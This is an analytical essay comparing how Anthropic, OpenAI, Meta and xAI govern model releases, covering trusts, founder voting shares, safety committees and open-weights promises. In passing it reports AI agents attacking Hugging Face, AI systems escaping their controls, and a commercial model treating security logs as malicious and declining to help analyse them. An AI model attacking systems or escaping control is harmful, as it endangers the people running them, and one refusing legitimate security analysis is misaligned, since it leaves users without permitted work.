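The founders acquired this power late. The Legal 500 compared Anthropic's seven drafts of the prospectus and found that the first had no founder share and left control with the trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (September 2026) relayed a report that the company was asking its existing shareholders to approve the new structure, which resembled one at the software company Palantir. The Legal 500 notes that the company issues the Class F share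 immediately before the public offering, which gives the founders a majority of the general votes, although the trust was meant to oversee them.

### How much of the board the trust controls

Accounts of the trust's power over the board differ. Stokel-Walker writes that it can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report, the trust elects three directors by itself, and the other shareholders, led by the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal. The founders will probably control this committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on it.

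Both accounts can be correct, since the seventh seat formally belongs to the trust. But without the founders' cooperation, the trust can replace only three directors, which is less than a majority.

Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees. In October 2026 there were four:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
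- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that its board had chosen the first five trustees and that trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Only Shah remains from the original five. The founders' direct influence over appointments should therefore have faded, though trustees may still prefer successors who get along with the company.

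It is less clear how the founders could change or remove the trust. In the 2023 announcement, Anthropic described "failsafe" rules that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Stokel-Walker writes that changing the 2026 structure would require substantial agreement among several parties. Thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This fits Business Standard's report that employees' special shares would break ties on some corporate issues.

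If thezvi is right, Anthropic's staff would decide whether the trust survived a fight with the founders. The employees with the most Class E votes have pledged the most stock to charity, so they may care more than most about the company's mission. But they also work for the founders, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board. KSL reports that if someone who does not share Anthropic's mission obtained the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, although the public could not sue to enforce them.

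The trust has no known right to approve a release. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model was safe enough to release. Before a release, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the trust. This notice would give the trustees time to act, but the company did not need their consent. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. A board can usually change such a policy more easily than a charter.

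The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee may be well placed to warn the other directors.

### Three disputes at Anthropic

Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model and the trustees think it is too dangerous. Four of the seven directors could order him to wait, or dismiss him. If any of the trust's three directors favour the release, the trustees can replace them. Under Delaware law, the trust could probably do this by written consent on the same day, unless the charter forbids it. The 20-day notice rule that slows a controlling founder at a listed company covers registered stock, and the trust's single share is not offered to the public.

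If the founders' three directors supported the chief executive, the trust's three directors would still need the seventh director's vote to stop the release. An abstention would let it go ahead, because a three-to-three vote would not pass the motion, and the trustees could not remove the seventh director without the nominating committee. With the seventh director's vote, the board could stop the release as soon as it could meet. Even a vote soon after the launch would be useful, because Anthropic sells access to its main models and can switch them off.

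The trustees might instead want a model released, perhaps because it would help hospitals defend themselves against cyberattacks, and the founders might refuse. The trust would still need four votes, but this time a tied board would leave the model withheld, so the founders would get their way immediately without acting.

Even with the seventh director's support, the trust's side would have trouble forcing a release. The board could order one and dismiss a chief executive who refused. But Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, McCandlish its chief architect and Brown its chief compute officer. A new chief executive would need their cooperation or have to replace them, which could take months.

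The trust's power is weakest in a dispute over a single model, where management can act first and a divided board cannot stop it. The power is more useful over several years, because the trustees can choose directors who will ask difficult questions and may eventually support a change of chief executive.

Public shareholders who object to a delay have fewer options than the trustees. They hold less than 39% of the general votes, and they do not vote on releases. The founders could outvote them in director elections at the annual meeting. Even if the founders deadlocked, Class A investors could choose only the three directors whom the trust does not nominate. Shareholders could sue, but a public benefit corporation's directors can usually defend a delay as a reasonable balance of interests. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its mission might lead it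 to delay or abandon opportunities, so they could not easily claim to have been misled.

The founders would therefore win any vote over a delay, but the company would still have to pay its bills. Thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has committed around $450 billion to cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue in the 12 months to September 2026 was $35 billion. Anthropic can afford a short delay, since it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and its revenue was growing quickly. A delay of a year or more might force it to ask the investors who opposed the delay for money.

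### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI's limits came partly from public officials. Its non-profit wanted to restructure the business it controlled, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, could have challenged the plan. In October 2025 both agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted their conditions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the commercial company but kept the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors.

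Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published her conditions for OpenAI on 28 October 2025. When the commercial company's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors, who must balance the company's mission against those interests. OpenAI must also give Jennings's office advance notice of significant changes to its governance. Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors who did not sit on the commercial board.

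The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over releases, because the memorandum with California lets it order a halt. It can also require changes to safety procedures. In late 2025 it had four members, and its chair, Zico Kolter, was the only one who did not also sit on the commercial company's board.

Since then, the foundation has gained another director from outside the commercial board. Stokel-Walker reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. He attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. He joined a month before Delaware's deadline, so the foundation may have appointed him to meet the state's condition as much as out of a wish for more independence.

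The first of the three disputes would go differently at OpenAI. Under these rules, Altman or his designate still makes the first decision, but if the committee objects, it can overrule that decision and order a halt as soon as it meets, without first winning a vote on the commercial board or replacing anyone.

If Altman ignored the order, the foundation could replace the commercial directors with new ones, who could then dismiss him. California's attorney general could also sue to enforce the memorandum, though a lawsuit would probably take longer than a launch. But if the committee learns of a danger too late or chooses not to act, Altman's decision stands.

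Altman's supporters on the foundation's board might also try to replace committee members who opposed the release. Boards usually choose the members of their own committees, so they might succeed if a majority of the foundation's directors wanted the release. Most of those directors also sit on the commercial board. This would be riskier than replacing directors at a company that answers only to its founder, because two attorneys general would be watching.

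| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer, under the 2024 policy | Chief executive or a designated alternative |
| Outside body that can halt a release directly | None known | Safety and Security Committee |
| Directors the outside body can replace alone | Three of seven | All |
| What it takes to stop the chief executive | Four directors, including the seventh | An order from the committee |
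| Fastest likely halt | When the board meets, if the seventh director agrees | When the committee meets |
| Who might remove the check | Founders and employees together, according to thezvi | A majority of the foundation's directors, under the attorneys general's scrutiny |

OpenAI therefore has the stronger formal check on a dangerous release. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder can replace directors who object, and no trust or foundation has a right to choose other directors.

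### Would the overseers use their powers?

A trustee or committee member needs information, independence and the willingness to upset colleagues. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls Anthropic's trust "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks the founders, who helped choose the first trustees, may have picked people who understood the mission or people who were unlikely to challenge them.

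Anthropic argues that it has kept the trustees independent by minimising their exposure to its financial performance. The structure of the Class T share supports this claim, since the share pays nothing and the trust cannot sell it. The trustees therefore have little financial reason to approve a release, though they may still have personal ties to the company or want to keep a prestigious position.

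Directors the trust appoints can have financial interests in the company. Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) reports that the trust chose Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025. Shah cited his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society. Hastings is now Anthropic's lead independent director. He holds 9,410 shares, and a charitable fund he established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the listing, according to Financial Express. Any profit on the fund's investment would go to charity, but the investment would still give him a reason to want the company to do well.

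The Hastings appointment shows that the trust can fill a board seat, but Anthropic's executives welcomed him, so it does not show what would happen if the trust and the founders disagreed. A better test would be the trust using its power to remove a director, especially one who had supported a release that the trustees opposed.

Thezvi argues that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The current trustees are best known for work in health, national security, economics and physics, which partly supports this. Trustees without a background in AI may depend on Anthropic's staff to explain whether a model is dangerous. A defender could reply that a former central banker is used to making unpopular decisions under pressure, and that technical experts in such a small field often have friends at the companies they oversee.

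Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Boston 25 News that the trust cannot control directors' everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of them. He thinks the publicity that comes with a listing could be as powerful as the special shares, because investors will ask more questions and the company will want their confidence. But publicity helps most when outsiders know a decision is coming, and a dispute over an unannounced model could be over before any investor heard about it.

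OpenAI's critics focus on its overlapping boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that when directors serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Whitehead adds that many of these directors joined after Altman's return in 2023. Aprill still considers the agreements with the attorneys general stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly to distribute grants.

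There is a practical case for some overlap, because a foundation director who attends the commercial board's meetings learns about planned releases early instead of waiting for official reports that may come too late. Letting Kolter and Christiano observe those meetings is a reasonable compromise because it informs them without making them responsible for profits. The arrangement would protect releases better if directors like them formed a majority of the safety committee.

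Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told Boston 25 News that people in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe their work is good for humanity without asking how anyone would measure that. This is a problem for both companies because trustees can judge a missed revenue target from the accounts but have no similar figure for public benefit. Trustees can more easily enforce a safety threshold set before testing, although the company can usually rewrite it.

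### The case for founders as stewards

Anthropic justifies the Class F share by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* notes that the arrangement spreads power among seven people, while SpaceX's concentrates it in Musk. The seven left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed together since. If Dario Amodei lost interest in safety, he would still need the support of three of the others to direct the Class F vote.

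If each of the seven founders independently had a 10% chance of abandoning the mission, the chance that at least four would do so would be about 0.3%. But the founders work together, face the same competitors and own the same stock, and two are siblings, so whatever changed one person's mind might easily change several. The group's real advantage over a single founder is probably much smaller than this figure suggests. The group vote also does not cover ordinary releases, which management can make without consulting Founder LLC.

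Amodei has defended Anthropic by pointing to choices that cost it money. In a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, covered in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he lists, among others, supporting California's SB 53, filtering biological information aggressively, delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Thezvi accepts that these choices were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

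Calvin's own list of objections gives reasons to doubt the founders' reliability. It includes Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Calvin also objects to the 2026 version of the company's safety framework, which dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. This change is the most relevant to the founders' reliability because it weakened a promise that would have limited them.

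Both lists are evidence about the executives' judgement. Neither includes a case where the trust or the board changed an executive's mind, so a good record would justify confidence in the present founders without proving that the structure would restrain different ones. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its warnings to investors. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company acknowledged that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and that it described the model as having no direct precedent among public companies.

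The Straits Times compares the founders' claim with the record of other companies whose leaders could ignore investors. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised them at annual meetings. Meta's case shows that outside shareholders sometimes notice a danger to the public before a controlling founder acts on it, though it does not predict what will happen at Anthropic. Under Anthropic's structure, the trust would have to give that warning, because the founders can outvote everyone else.

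### OpenAI before a listing

OpenAI was still private when Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, although Whitehead had written earlier in 2026 that both companies might go public that year. When it restructured in October 2025, OpenAI said Altman would receive no equity in the new company. Without a stake, he would not share directly in the losses from a bad release, but he would also gain less from a profitable one than a founder with a large holding.

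A listing could change this. Anthropic added the founders' 50.1% to its plans while preparing its prospectus, and OpenAI could likewise create high-vote shares for Altman or other executives. Those shares would give them little control over releases as long as the foundation still chose every director. An amendment that let ordinary shareholders elect some directors would matter more, and under the Delaware conditions OpenAI would have to notify the attorney general first.

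## The release record at Meta: open weights promised, withheld and resumed

Meta has no trust or foundation that can overrule its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He held a majority of the votes when the company released its first Llama language model in 2023, and still did in late 2026. In between, Meta published the weights of its best models, withheld the next ones, then published some again. Because Zuckerberg's control did not change, it cannot alone explain either change in policy, though it may explain why nobody else had to agree to them.

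### Promises and releases side by side

Zuckerberg usually writes "open source" where "open weights" would be more exact. In February 2023, Meta released the first Llama only to approved researchers, but copies were circulating online within about a week. Meta released Llama 2 in July and allowed most commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users, including its largest rivals, had to ask for permission first.

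Zuckerberg made his fullest case for openness on 23 July 2024, in a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta released Llama 3.1 the same day, including a version with 405 billion parameters, its largest model at the time. He argued that developers want models they can adapt and that no supplier can take away from them. He also wrote that Meta did not want to depend on a rival's AI the way it depends on Apple's rules for iPhone apps. Because Meta did not sell access to its models, he argued, publishing them did not reduce its revenue.

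The letter did not promise that Meta would publish every later model. Three months earlier, Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing its models openly if their capabilities changed so much that doing so seemed irresponsible. His July 2025 statement was therefore less of a change than it seemed. Fortune (2025) quotes him as writing that superintelligence, his term for AI beyond human ability, would "raise novel safety concerns", and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". He still wanted to share the benefits as widely as possible, so the statement was compatible with almost any release policy.

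Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without its weights. In July, it opened version 1.1 to outside developers through an API, according to PPC Land, an advertising trade publication. On 10 August, Zuckerberg promised in *The Future is for Everyone* that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon".

PPC Land points out that the essay does not specify a model, licence or date. Meta supplied some of these details the same day. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg*, Meta opened the weights of Muse Glimmer, which it billed as one of the best models of its size, and said that a version of Muse Spark 1.2 would follow within weeks. In October it published Muse Spark Open under a licence with restrictions. Meta appears to have kept its promise, though the release took between seven and twelve weeks.

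| Date | What Zuckerberg or Meta said | What Meta released | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | The model is for research | First Llama | Weights for approved researchers, soon leaked |
| July 2023 | Most businesses may use the model | Llama 2 | Open weights with licence limits |
| April 2024 | Meta might stop if publishing became irresponsible | Llama 3 | Open weights with licence limits |
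| July 2024 | Open source is the path forward | Llama 3.1 | Open weights with licence limits |
| April 2025 | A much larger model, Behemoth, is in training | Two Llama 4 models | Open weights with licence limits |
| July 2025 | Meta will be careful about what it opens | No new model | None |
| April 2026 | Meta will open some later models, according to press reports | Muse Spark | Weights withheld |
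| July 2026 | The model supports American leadership in AI | Muse Spark 1.1 | Access through an interface |
| August 2026 | Meta will resume some open releases, and directors will approve safety criteria | Muse Glimmer | Open weights |
| October 2026 | Announced in August | Muse Spark Open | Open weights with licence limits |

Meta released no new open model in its main series for the sixteen months between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer. The promise that ended this gap was to open "some" models, which is narrower than Meta's earlier practice. In July 2024 Meta published the largest model it had, but under the new promise it could publish a small or older model and withhold its best.

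Licence limits can protect Meta's sales better than they protect the public, because Meta can enforce them against a large company that hosts the model but hardly at all against an anonymous user.

### Why Meta stopped publishing

Llama 4 disappointed many developers in the spring of 2025. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Kantrowitz (2026) in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* that this happened because Meta had put all its ideas into Llama 3 and left nobody exploring new methods for its successor. Meta fell behind on reasoning and on mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of a model for each request. Bosworth says the disappointment persuaded Zuckerberg to treat AI as the foundation of the whole company, after years of treating it as one bet among many.

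This is good evidence for why Meta built a new laboratory and hired expensive researchers. It does not explain why Meta kept the laboratory's first model closed, because a company loses little by giving away a weak model. The failure probably contributed to that decision indirectly, by making Zuckerberg want a model good enough to sell.

Cost also does not explain Meta's release decisions well. PPC Land reports that Meta's capital spending reached $31.08 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $17.01 billion a year earlier, while its free cash flow fell from $8.55 billion to $784 million. But money already spent on training is gone whether or not Meta publishes the weights, so spending can affect the decision only by making new revenue more urgent. Zuckerberg announced the return to open releases twelve days after Meta reported the fall in free cash flow, when the pressure to charge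 for every model should have been greatest.

Meta's plans for paid products explain more of the change. In *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, Griffin and Wagner of Bloomberg write that Meta began to prioritize proprietary models it could charge for. Zuckerberg had argued in his 2024 letter that openness cost Meta no revenue because Meta did not sell access to its models, but that argument fails once it does. Outside developers could not use the new interface until three months after Muse Spark appeared, but this is to be expected, because a company that intends to sell a model has to withhold the weights before the first sale. Meta's revenue from access is unknown, so outsiders cannot tell whether openness had already become expensive or only risked becoming so.

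Zuckerberg gave safety as his reason in July 2025. His statement expressed a general worry about future models. It cannot have been based on tests of Muse, because Meta had announced the laboratory that built Muse only a month earlier. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which followed from commitments the company signed in May 2024, set rules for acting on such worries. It covers catastrophic outcomes from developing or releasing Meta's most advanced models. Under the 2025 version, Meta would not release a model it placed in the high-risk tier.

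Meta published a safety report with Muse Spark 1.1 that covered chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. A company can reasonably conclude from such tests that a model is safe enough to offer through an interface but too dangerous to release as open weights, since users who have the weights can remove the safeguards. Yet within months Meta promised to open a version of the next model in the series. If Meta closed Muse Spark because it was dangerous, something must have changed. Meta might have weakened the open version or revised its view of the risk. Comparing the test results for the closed and open versions would help settle which, by showing whether a dangerous score had fallen.

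Meta turned away from openness in 2025 despite political support for open models and pressure from competitors. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had drawn worldwide attention that January by publishing a strong reasoning model, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models a week before Zuckerberg announced his caution.

### Why it resumed

Zuckerberg said Meta could resume open releases because its new laboratory was "up and running". That is a sensible reason for a pause in 2025, when the researchers had just arrived, but by April 2026 the same laboratory had finished Muse Spark and Meta still withheld the weights.

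Axios reported in April that Meta would return to some open releases. Meta was therefore preparing the change before the public quarrel over open models broke out in the summer and before the August essay announced it. Meta may have intended a mixed policy from the start of the Muse series, with the newest models for sale and others free to download.

The summer's politics can still explain why Zuckerberg announced the plan so prominently. In July, 77 firms including Meta signed a letter about open-weight models, and critics accused Anthropic of seeking to ban them. But according to The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*, Anthropic's chief executive said he wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. In his essay, Zuckerberg opposes policies that would slow American releases and asks Washington to ease restrictions on training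 data and on distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A company that publishes American models is in a better position to request these changes than one that withholds its models.

In The Week's *Meta*, a collection of press commentary, Will Oremus of The Atlantic calls the message conveniently timed because Americans were turning against data centres and reading about AI systems that had escaped their controls. He is right about the timing, but the announcement may be sincere as well as politically useful.

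Chinese models give Meta another reason to publish its own, because it has less fee income to lose when rivals of similar quality are free. An incident that summer showed demand for models that customers can run themselves. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial tools, including Anthropic's Claude Opus, which treated the attack logs as potentially malicious. The staff then turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines. Zuckerberg cited Hugging Face's use of open models in his essay and argued that American open models should lead the field.

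Competition from China cannot fully explain why Meta resumed open releases, because it was already strong when Meta closed its models. By August 2026, Meta now had a product to sell and could choose which models to give away alongside it. In his July interview, Bosworth said that a leading model does not win by itself and that Meta's advantage lies in combining one with products, distribution and the consumer experience. An executive who believes this has less to fear from copies of the model. The theory of cheap complements leads to the same conclusion. The economic model by Xu and colleagues also produces a similar sequence of closing and partial reopening, without any change in the owner's convictions.

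### Who made the decisions

Accounts from inside Meta mostly describe Zuckerberg deciding with a few advisers. Witman (2026) reports in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that Meta Superintelligence Labs grew out of a phone call between Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The chief financial officer warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", but Zuckerberg went ahead with a bet of more than $100 billion. Bosworth says Zuckerberg entered "founder mode" and personally pursued computing power and researchers.

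In the memo announcing the laboratory, which Fortune (2025) published, Zuckerberg made Wang chief AI officer and placed Meta's AI research and product teams under him. He also told staff that Meta's company structure let it act with greater conviction and boldness. Two weeks later, the New York Times reported that Wang and a few senior colleagues had discussed abandoning Behemoth, the large Llama 4 model that Meta had planned to release openly, in favour of a closed one. Wang may well have argued for closed models, but any such change needed Zuckerberg's approval.

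Public documents describe the board's role only in general terms. In Meta's (2024) proxy statement to shareholders, the lead independent director lists AI among the risks whose management the directors oversee. Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) gave one committee the main responsibility for helping the board with product compliance, including in AI development. No board vote on opening or closing a model has become public for either change in policy.

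The lack of any public record of objections is only weak evidence that Meta's directors did not dispute its release decisions. Their objections to Zuckerberg's October 2026 share plan became known because Meta described the negotiations in a securities filing. American rules don't require such a filing when a company changes its mind about releasing weights, so the directors might have argued for months over Muse Spark without the public finding out. But nothing suggests that they did, and in his own essay Zuckerberg treats release decisions as a matter over which a chief executive has extensive authority.

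### The terms of the August pledge

Near the end of the essay, Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed", and he proposes a role for Meta's directors. The table breaks down the pledge phrase by phrase.

| Exact words | What they offer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Meta "is implementing a governance structure" | Work under way on 10 August 2026 | When the structure takes effect |
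| "our independent board of directors" | A role for people other than managers | Whether Zuckerberg, who chairs the board, takes part |
| "the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models" | A vote on the standard | Who drafts the criteria, and whether Meta publishes them |
| "reviewing whether each model release adheres to the criteria" | A check on every release | Whether it comes before release, and what happens if a model fails |

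The directors would approve the criteria but only review the releases. Zuckerberg does not say that they could stop a model that fell short, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release. Meta's directors might still have great influence if they approved demanding criteria and management respected an unfavourable review. But under the pledge as written, management could also disagree with the review and release the model.

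The timing of the review matters most for open weights because Meta cannot recall them after publication, so a review that arrives a week later can only help with the next model.

Zuckerberg's pledge does not mention open weights, but "each model release" would ordinarily include publishing them and leaves no obvious exception. The directors would still need separate criteria for open models if they wanted to account for users who strip out safeguards. On biological and chemical misuse, the essay says that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. That approach is risky but workable for a model behind an interface. With published weights, Meta would learn of the harm after losing the means to prevent more of it. A board that took its task seriously would have to reject that part of the essay, or at least limit it to models Meta can withdraw.

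PPC Land also notes that a review adds a step between finishing a model and releasing it, which is in tension with the essay's warning that even a month's delay to American models could endanger the country's lead. The two are compatible if directors settle the criteria well in advance and then check the test results quickly. This may be why Zuckerberg chose to have directors approve criteria rather than models. It would also leave them least prepared for a model with a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the criteria.

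### Whether the pledge is in force

The board could give directors a new legal power by adopting a resolution or amending a committee's charter, and the company could do so by amending its bylaws or certificate of incorporation. An essay does not have that legal effect. Meta's committee charters date from June 2025, 14 months before the promise, so they cannot have carried it out, but they show the existing committee powers that the directors could expand.

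Meta's *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025) directs that committee to help the board oversee risk and strategy. Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025) gives that committee oversight of product and regulatory compliance. Either committee could conduct the new reviews. A third committee handles pay, nominations and governance. In July 2026, Meta listed no separate committee for AI safety.

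The risk committee's charter lets the full board act in the committee's place, except where the charter gives the committee sole authority. If Meta assigned the reviews to the committee without giving it sole authority over them, the board, which Zuckerberg chairs, could take a difficult decision away from it.

The clearest opportunity to make the pledge durable came in October, when Meta rewrote its certificate of incorporation to create non-voting shares. In its notice to shareholders, Meta says it needs the change to raise capital, pay staff and make acquisitions without diluting existing votes. It does not list approval of model releases as a reason. The directors were negotiating with Zuckerberg over something he wanted, and could naturally have asked for a clause on releases in return.

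Zuckerberg also left out the board when he next listed Meta's safety measures, in a September post (Zuckerberg, 2026). He mentions outside evaluators, a commitment about the use of computing power, and a delay to Muse for safety work, but not directors or their criteria. The omission proves little, since a short post need not be complete, but a working board review would have supported his argument that laboratories can restrain themselves.

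There is therefore no confirmation that the directors have received the power Zuckerberg promised, or that they used it on Muse Spark Open. Meta could settle both questions by publishing the criteria, the date of the board's approval and the result of the review. Meta released Muse Glimmer on the day of the pledge, when it said it was still setting up the structure. The White House accord may produce a clearer record, because its signatories said they would aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January 2027, though that would be too late for Muse Spark Open.

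### Who would do the reviewing

In July 2026, Meta's board had eleven members besides Zuckerberg, including founders of technology companies, investors, a former ambassador and the head of the Ultimate Fighting Championship. None of their official biographies mentions work on testing AI models for danger. As at Anthropic, overseers without that background would depend on the company's staff to explain the test results. They could hire their own advisers, but the pledge does not guarantee them a budget.

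Some directors have long-standing ties to Zuckerberg. Peggy Alford was chief financial officer of his philanthropic organisation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, from 2017 to 2019. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, has been a director since 2008 and sits on the risk committee. Such ties make the label "independent" a weaker assurance than it sounds. Directors with these ties can still object to a release, and one who has known a founder for 18 years may find it easier to be frank with him.

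Meta's directors have resisted Zuckerberg before. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta deal explained* reports that three of them discussed resigning if he would not compromise in the dispute over the new shares. They were defending other shareholders' money, which is a familiar task for directors and one that courts will examine. An objection to a model's release would be based on harm to people outside the company, and the law would give directors less support for it.

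### How Zuckerberg could undo it

Where Meta records the pledge determines how hard it is to withdraw. If it exists only in the essay, Zuckerberg can withdraw it by publishing another. If the board has adopted it as a policy or put it in a committee charter, the board can repeal it, and he has the votes to elect the board. Under Delaware law, a bylaw or an ordinary clause in the certificate of incorporation would delay a holder of most of the votes by only about three weeks.

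A clause requiring a two-thirds vote to remove the directors in charge of the review, or to weaken their powers, would bind Zuckerberg, but he would have to approve it himself. Doing so would be a simple way to prove that he does not want to be the sole decision-maker, and he had not publicly offered to do it.

Meta could write a requirement for directors' approval into the safety framework that California's SB 53 obliges it to follow. It would then have to obtain the approval or risk a penalty, and it would have to disclose any material change to the framework within 30 days. This would leave Zuckerberg's voting power unchanged, and he could still have the requirement removed, but the directors, the press and the state would learn of the removal at about the time it happened.

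The phrase "is implementing" also gives outsiders some help, because it describes the present, while American securities law protects many forecasts. If nobody at Meta had begun any such work by 10 August 2026, the statement was untrue when Zuckerberg made it. An investor would still have to show that it mattered to the share price, which is hard for a promise about safety procedures. The Federal Trade Commission could more easily treat it as deceptive, but would need internal documents to show what was under way.

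### Two readings of the same record

Zuckerberg's defenders can say that his control made openness possible. Meta spent billions on models and gave them away, and a chief executive who feared dismissal might have charged for them or never built them. Zuckerberg made a similar claim in his 2025 memo, that his control allows Meta to be bold, and his reaction to the finance chief's warning supports it. Without his votes, investors worried about 2026 free cash flow would have had more power to stop the spending.

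Evidence is lacking that investors opposed open weights in particular. The AI proposals that Meta's shareholders voted on in 2026 concerned data and chatbots, not the release of models. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that openness cost the company no revenue. A hired executive could therefore have made the same decision on commercial grounds. OpenAI, which no founder controls, published two open-weight models in August 2025. There is thus a stronger case that Zuckerberg's control enabled Meta's spending than that it enabled the company's openness.

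The opposing reading is that Zuckerberg's control of Meta allowed him to go back on the promise. The record supports this reading more directly. In July 2024 Zuckerberg presented openness as Meta's path. He qualified that position a year later, and in April 2026 Meta released a flagship model without its weights. Developers who had built on Llama could keep the versions they had but had no right to a successor. Austin (2026), a former Meta vice president for civil rights, found the August essay's vision appealing but wondered which Mark Zuckerberg had written it. The columnist Dave Lee, also cited by The Week, thinks Zuckerberg has changed his positions too often for readers to rely on the latest one.

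But companies without a controlling founder also break promises of openness. OpenAI stopped publishing most of its main models when they became commercially useful, and Meta turned away from openness as it prepared to sell access. Commercial incentives are enough to explain why a company would want to withdraw such a promise. Zuckerberg's control meant that nobody could force him to keep Meta's promise, but it would also have protected him if he had wanted to keep it against his investors' wishes.

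If Zuckerberg stops releasing open models, he can resume later with limited harm to developers. After Llama 4, they waited 16 months for Meta's next open model and could use Chinese ones in the meantime. But if he dropped the board's safety review shortly before publishing a dangerous model, Meta could not recall the weights by restoring the review afterwards. Limiting his power to drop the safety pledge is therefore more important than limiting his power to drop the promise of openness.

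## The release record at xAI and DeepSeek

Founder control does not by itself make a developer open or cautious. Elon Musk and Liang Wenfeng control xAI and DeepSeek, respectively, at least as firmly as Zuckerberg controls Meta. DeepSeek usually publishes a model's weights at launch, while xAI has confirmed publishing the weights of only two versions of Grok, the second a year after that version launched. Neither company has been especially cautious.

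### Musk's promises to publish Grok

On 11 March 2024, eleven days after suing OpenAI over its founding mission, Musk said xAI would publish Grok that week. TRT World's *Elon Musk's xAI to release ChatGPT rival Grok publicly* reports that he had complained OpenAI had become too driven by profit. xAI kept the promise on 17 March. According to The Verge Today, it released the base weights of Grok-1, a 314-billion-parameter model, under the Apache 2.0 licence. xAI had not fine-tuned this version for conversation, so developers did not get the chatbot itself. It did not release the training data either.

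When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said the company would publish each version once its successor was fully out. He expected to publish Grok 2 within a few months, and it took six. According to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, he then promised to publish Grok 3 in about another six months, or around February 2026. When someone asked him that month whether Grok 3 would be open, he answered "Yes". The answer only repeated his pledge, although TechBriefly (2026) treated it as fulfillment.

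Nothing confirms that xAI has since published Grok 3. In September 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as SpaceX now calls its AI business, had nine repositories, and Grok-1 was the only model among them. Grok 3's absence from the page is weak evidence that it was not released, because xAI put Grok 2 on Hugging Face and could have done the same with Grok 3. But the release of such a well-known model would normally attract press coverage within a day.

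Musk also promised in 2026 that an older model with half a trillion parameters would become open later that year, according to Machine Heart's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model*.

| Promise | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024: publish Grok | The same week | Grok-1 published on time | Apache 2.0 |
| February 2025: publish Grok 2 | Within a few months | Published in August 2025 | xAI's own licence |
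| August 2025: publish Grok 3 | About February 2026 | No confirmed release | None |
| 2026: publish the half-trillion-parameter model | End of 2026 | No confirmed release | None |

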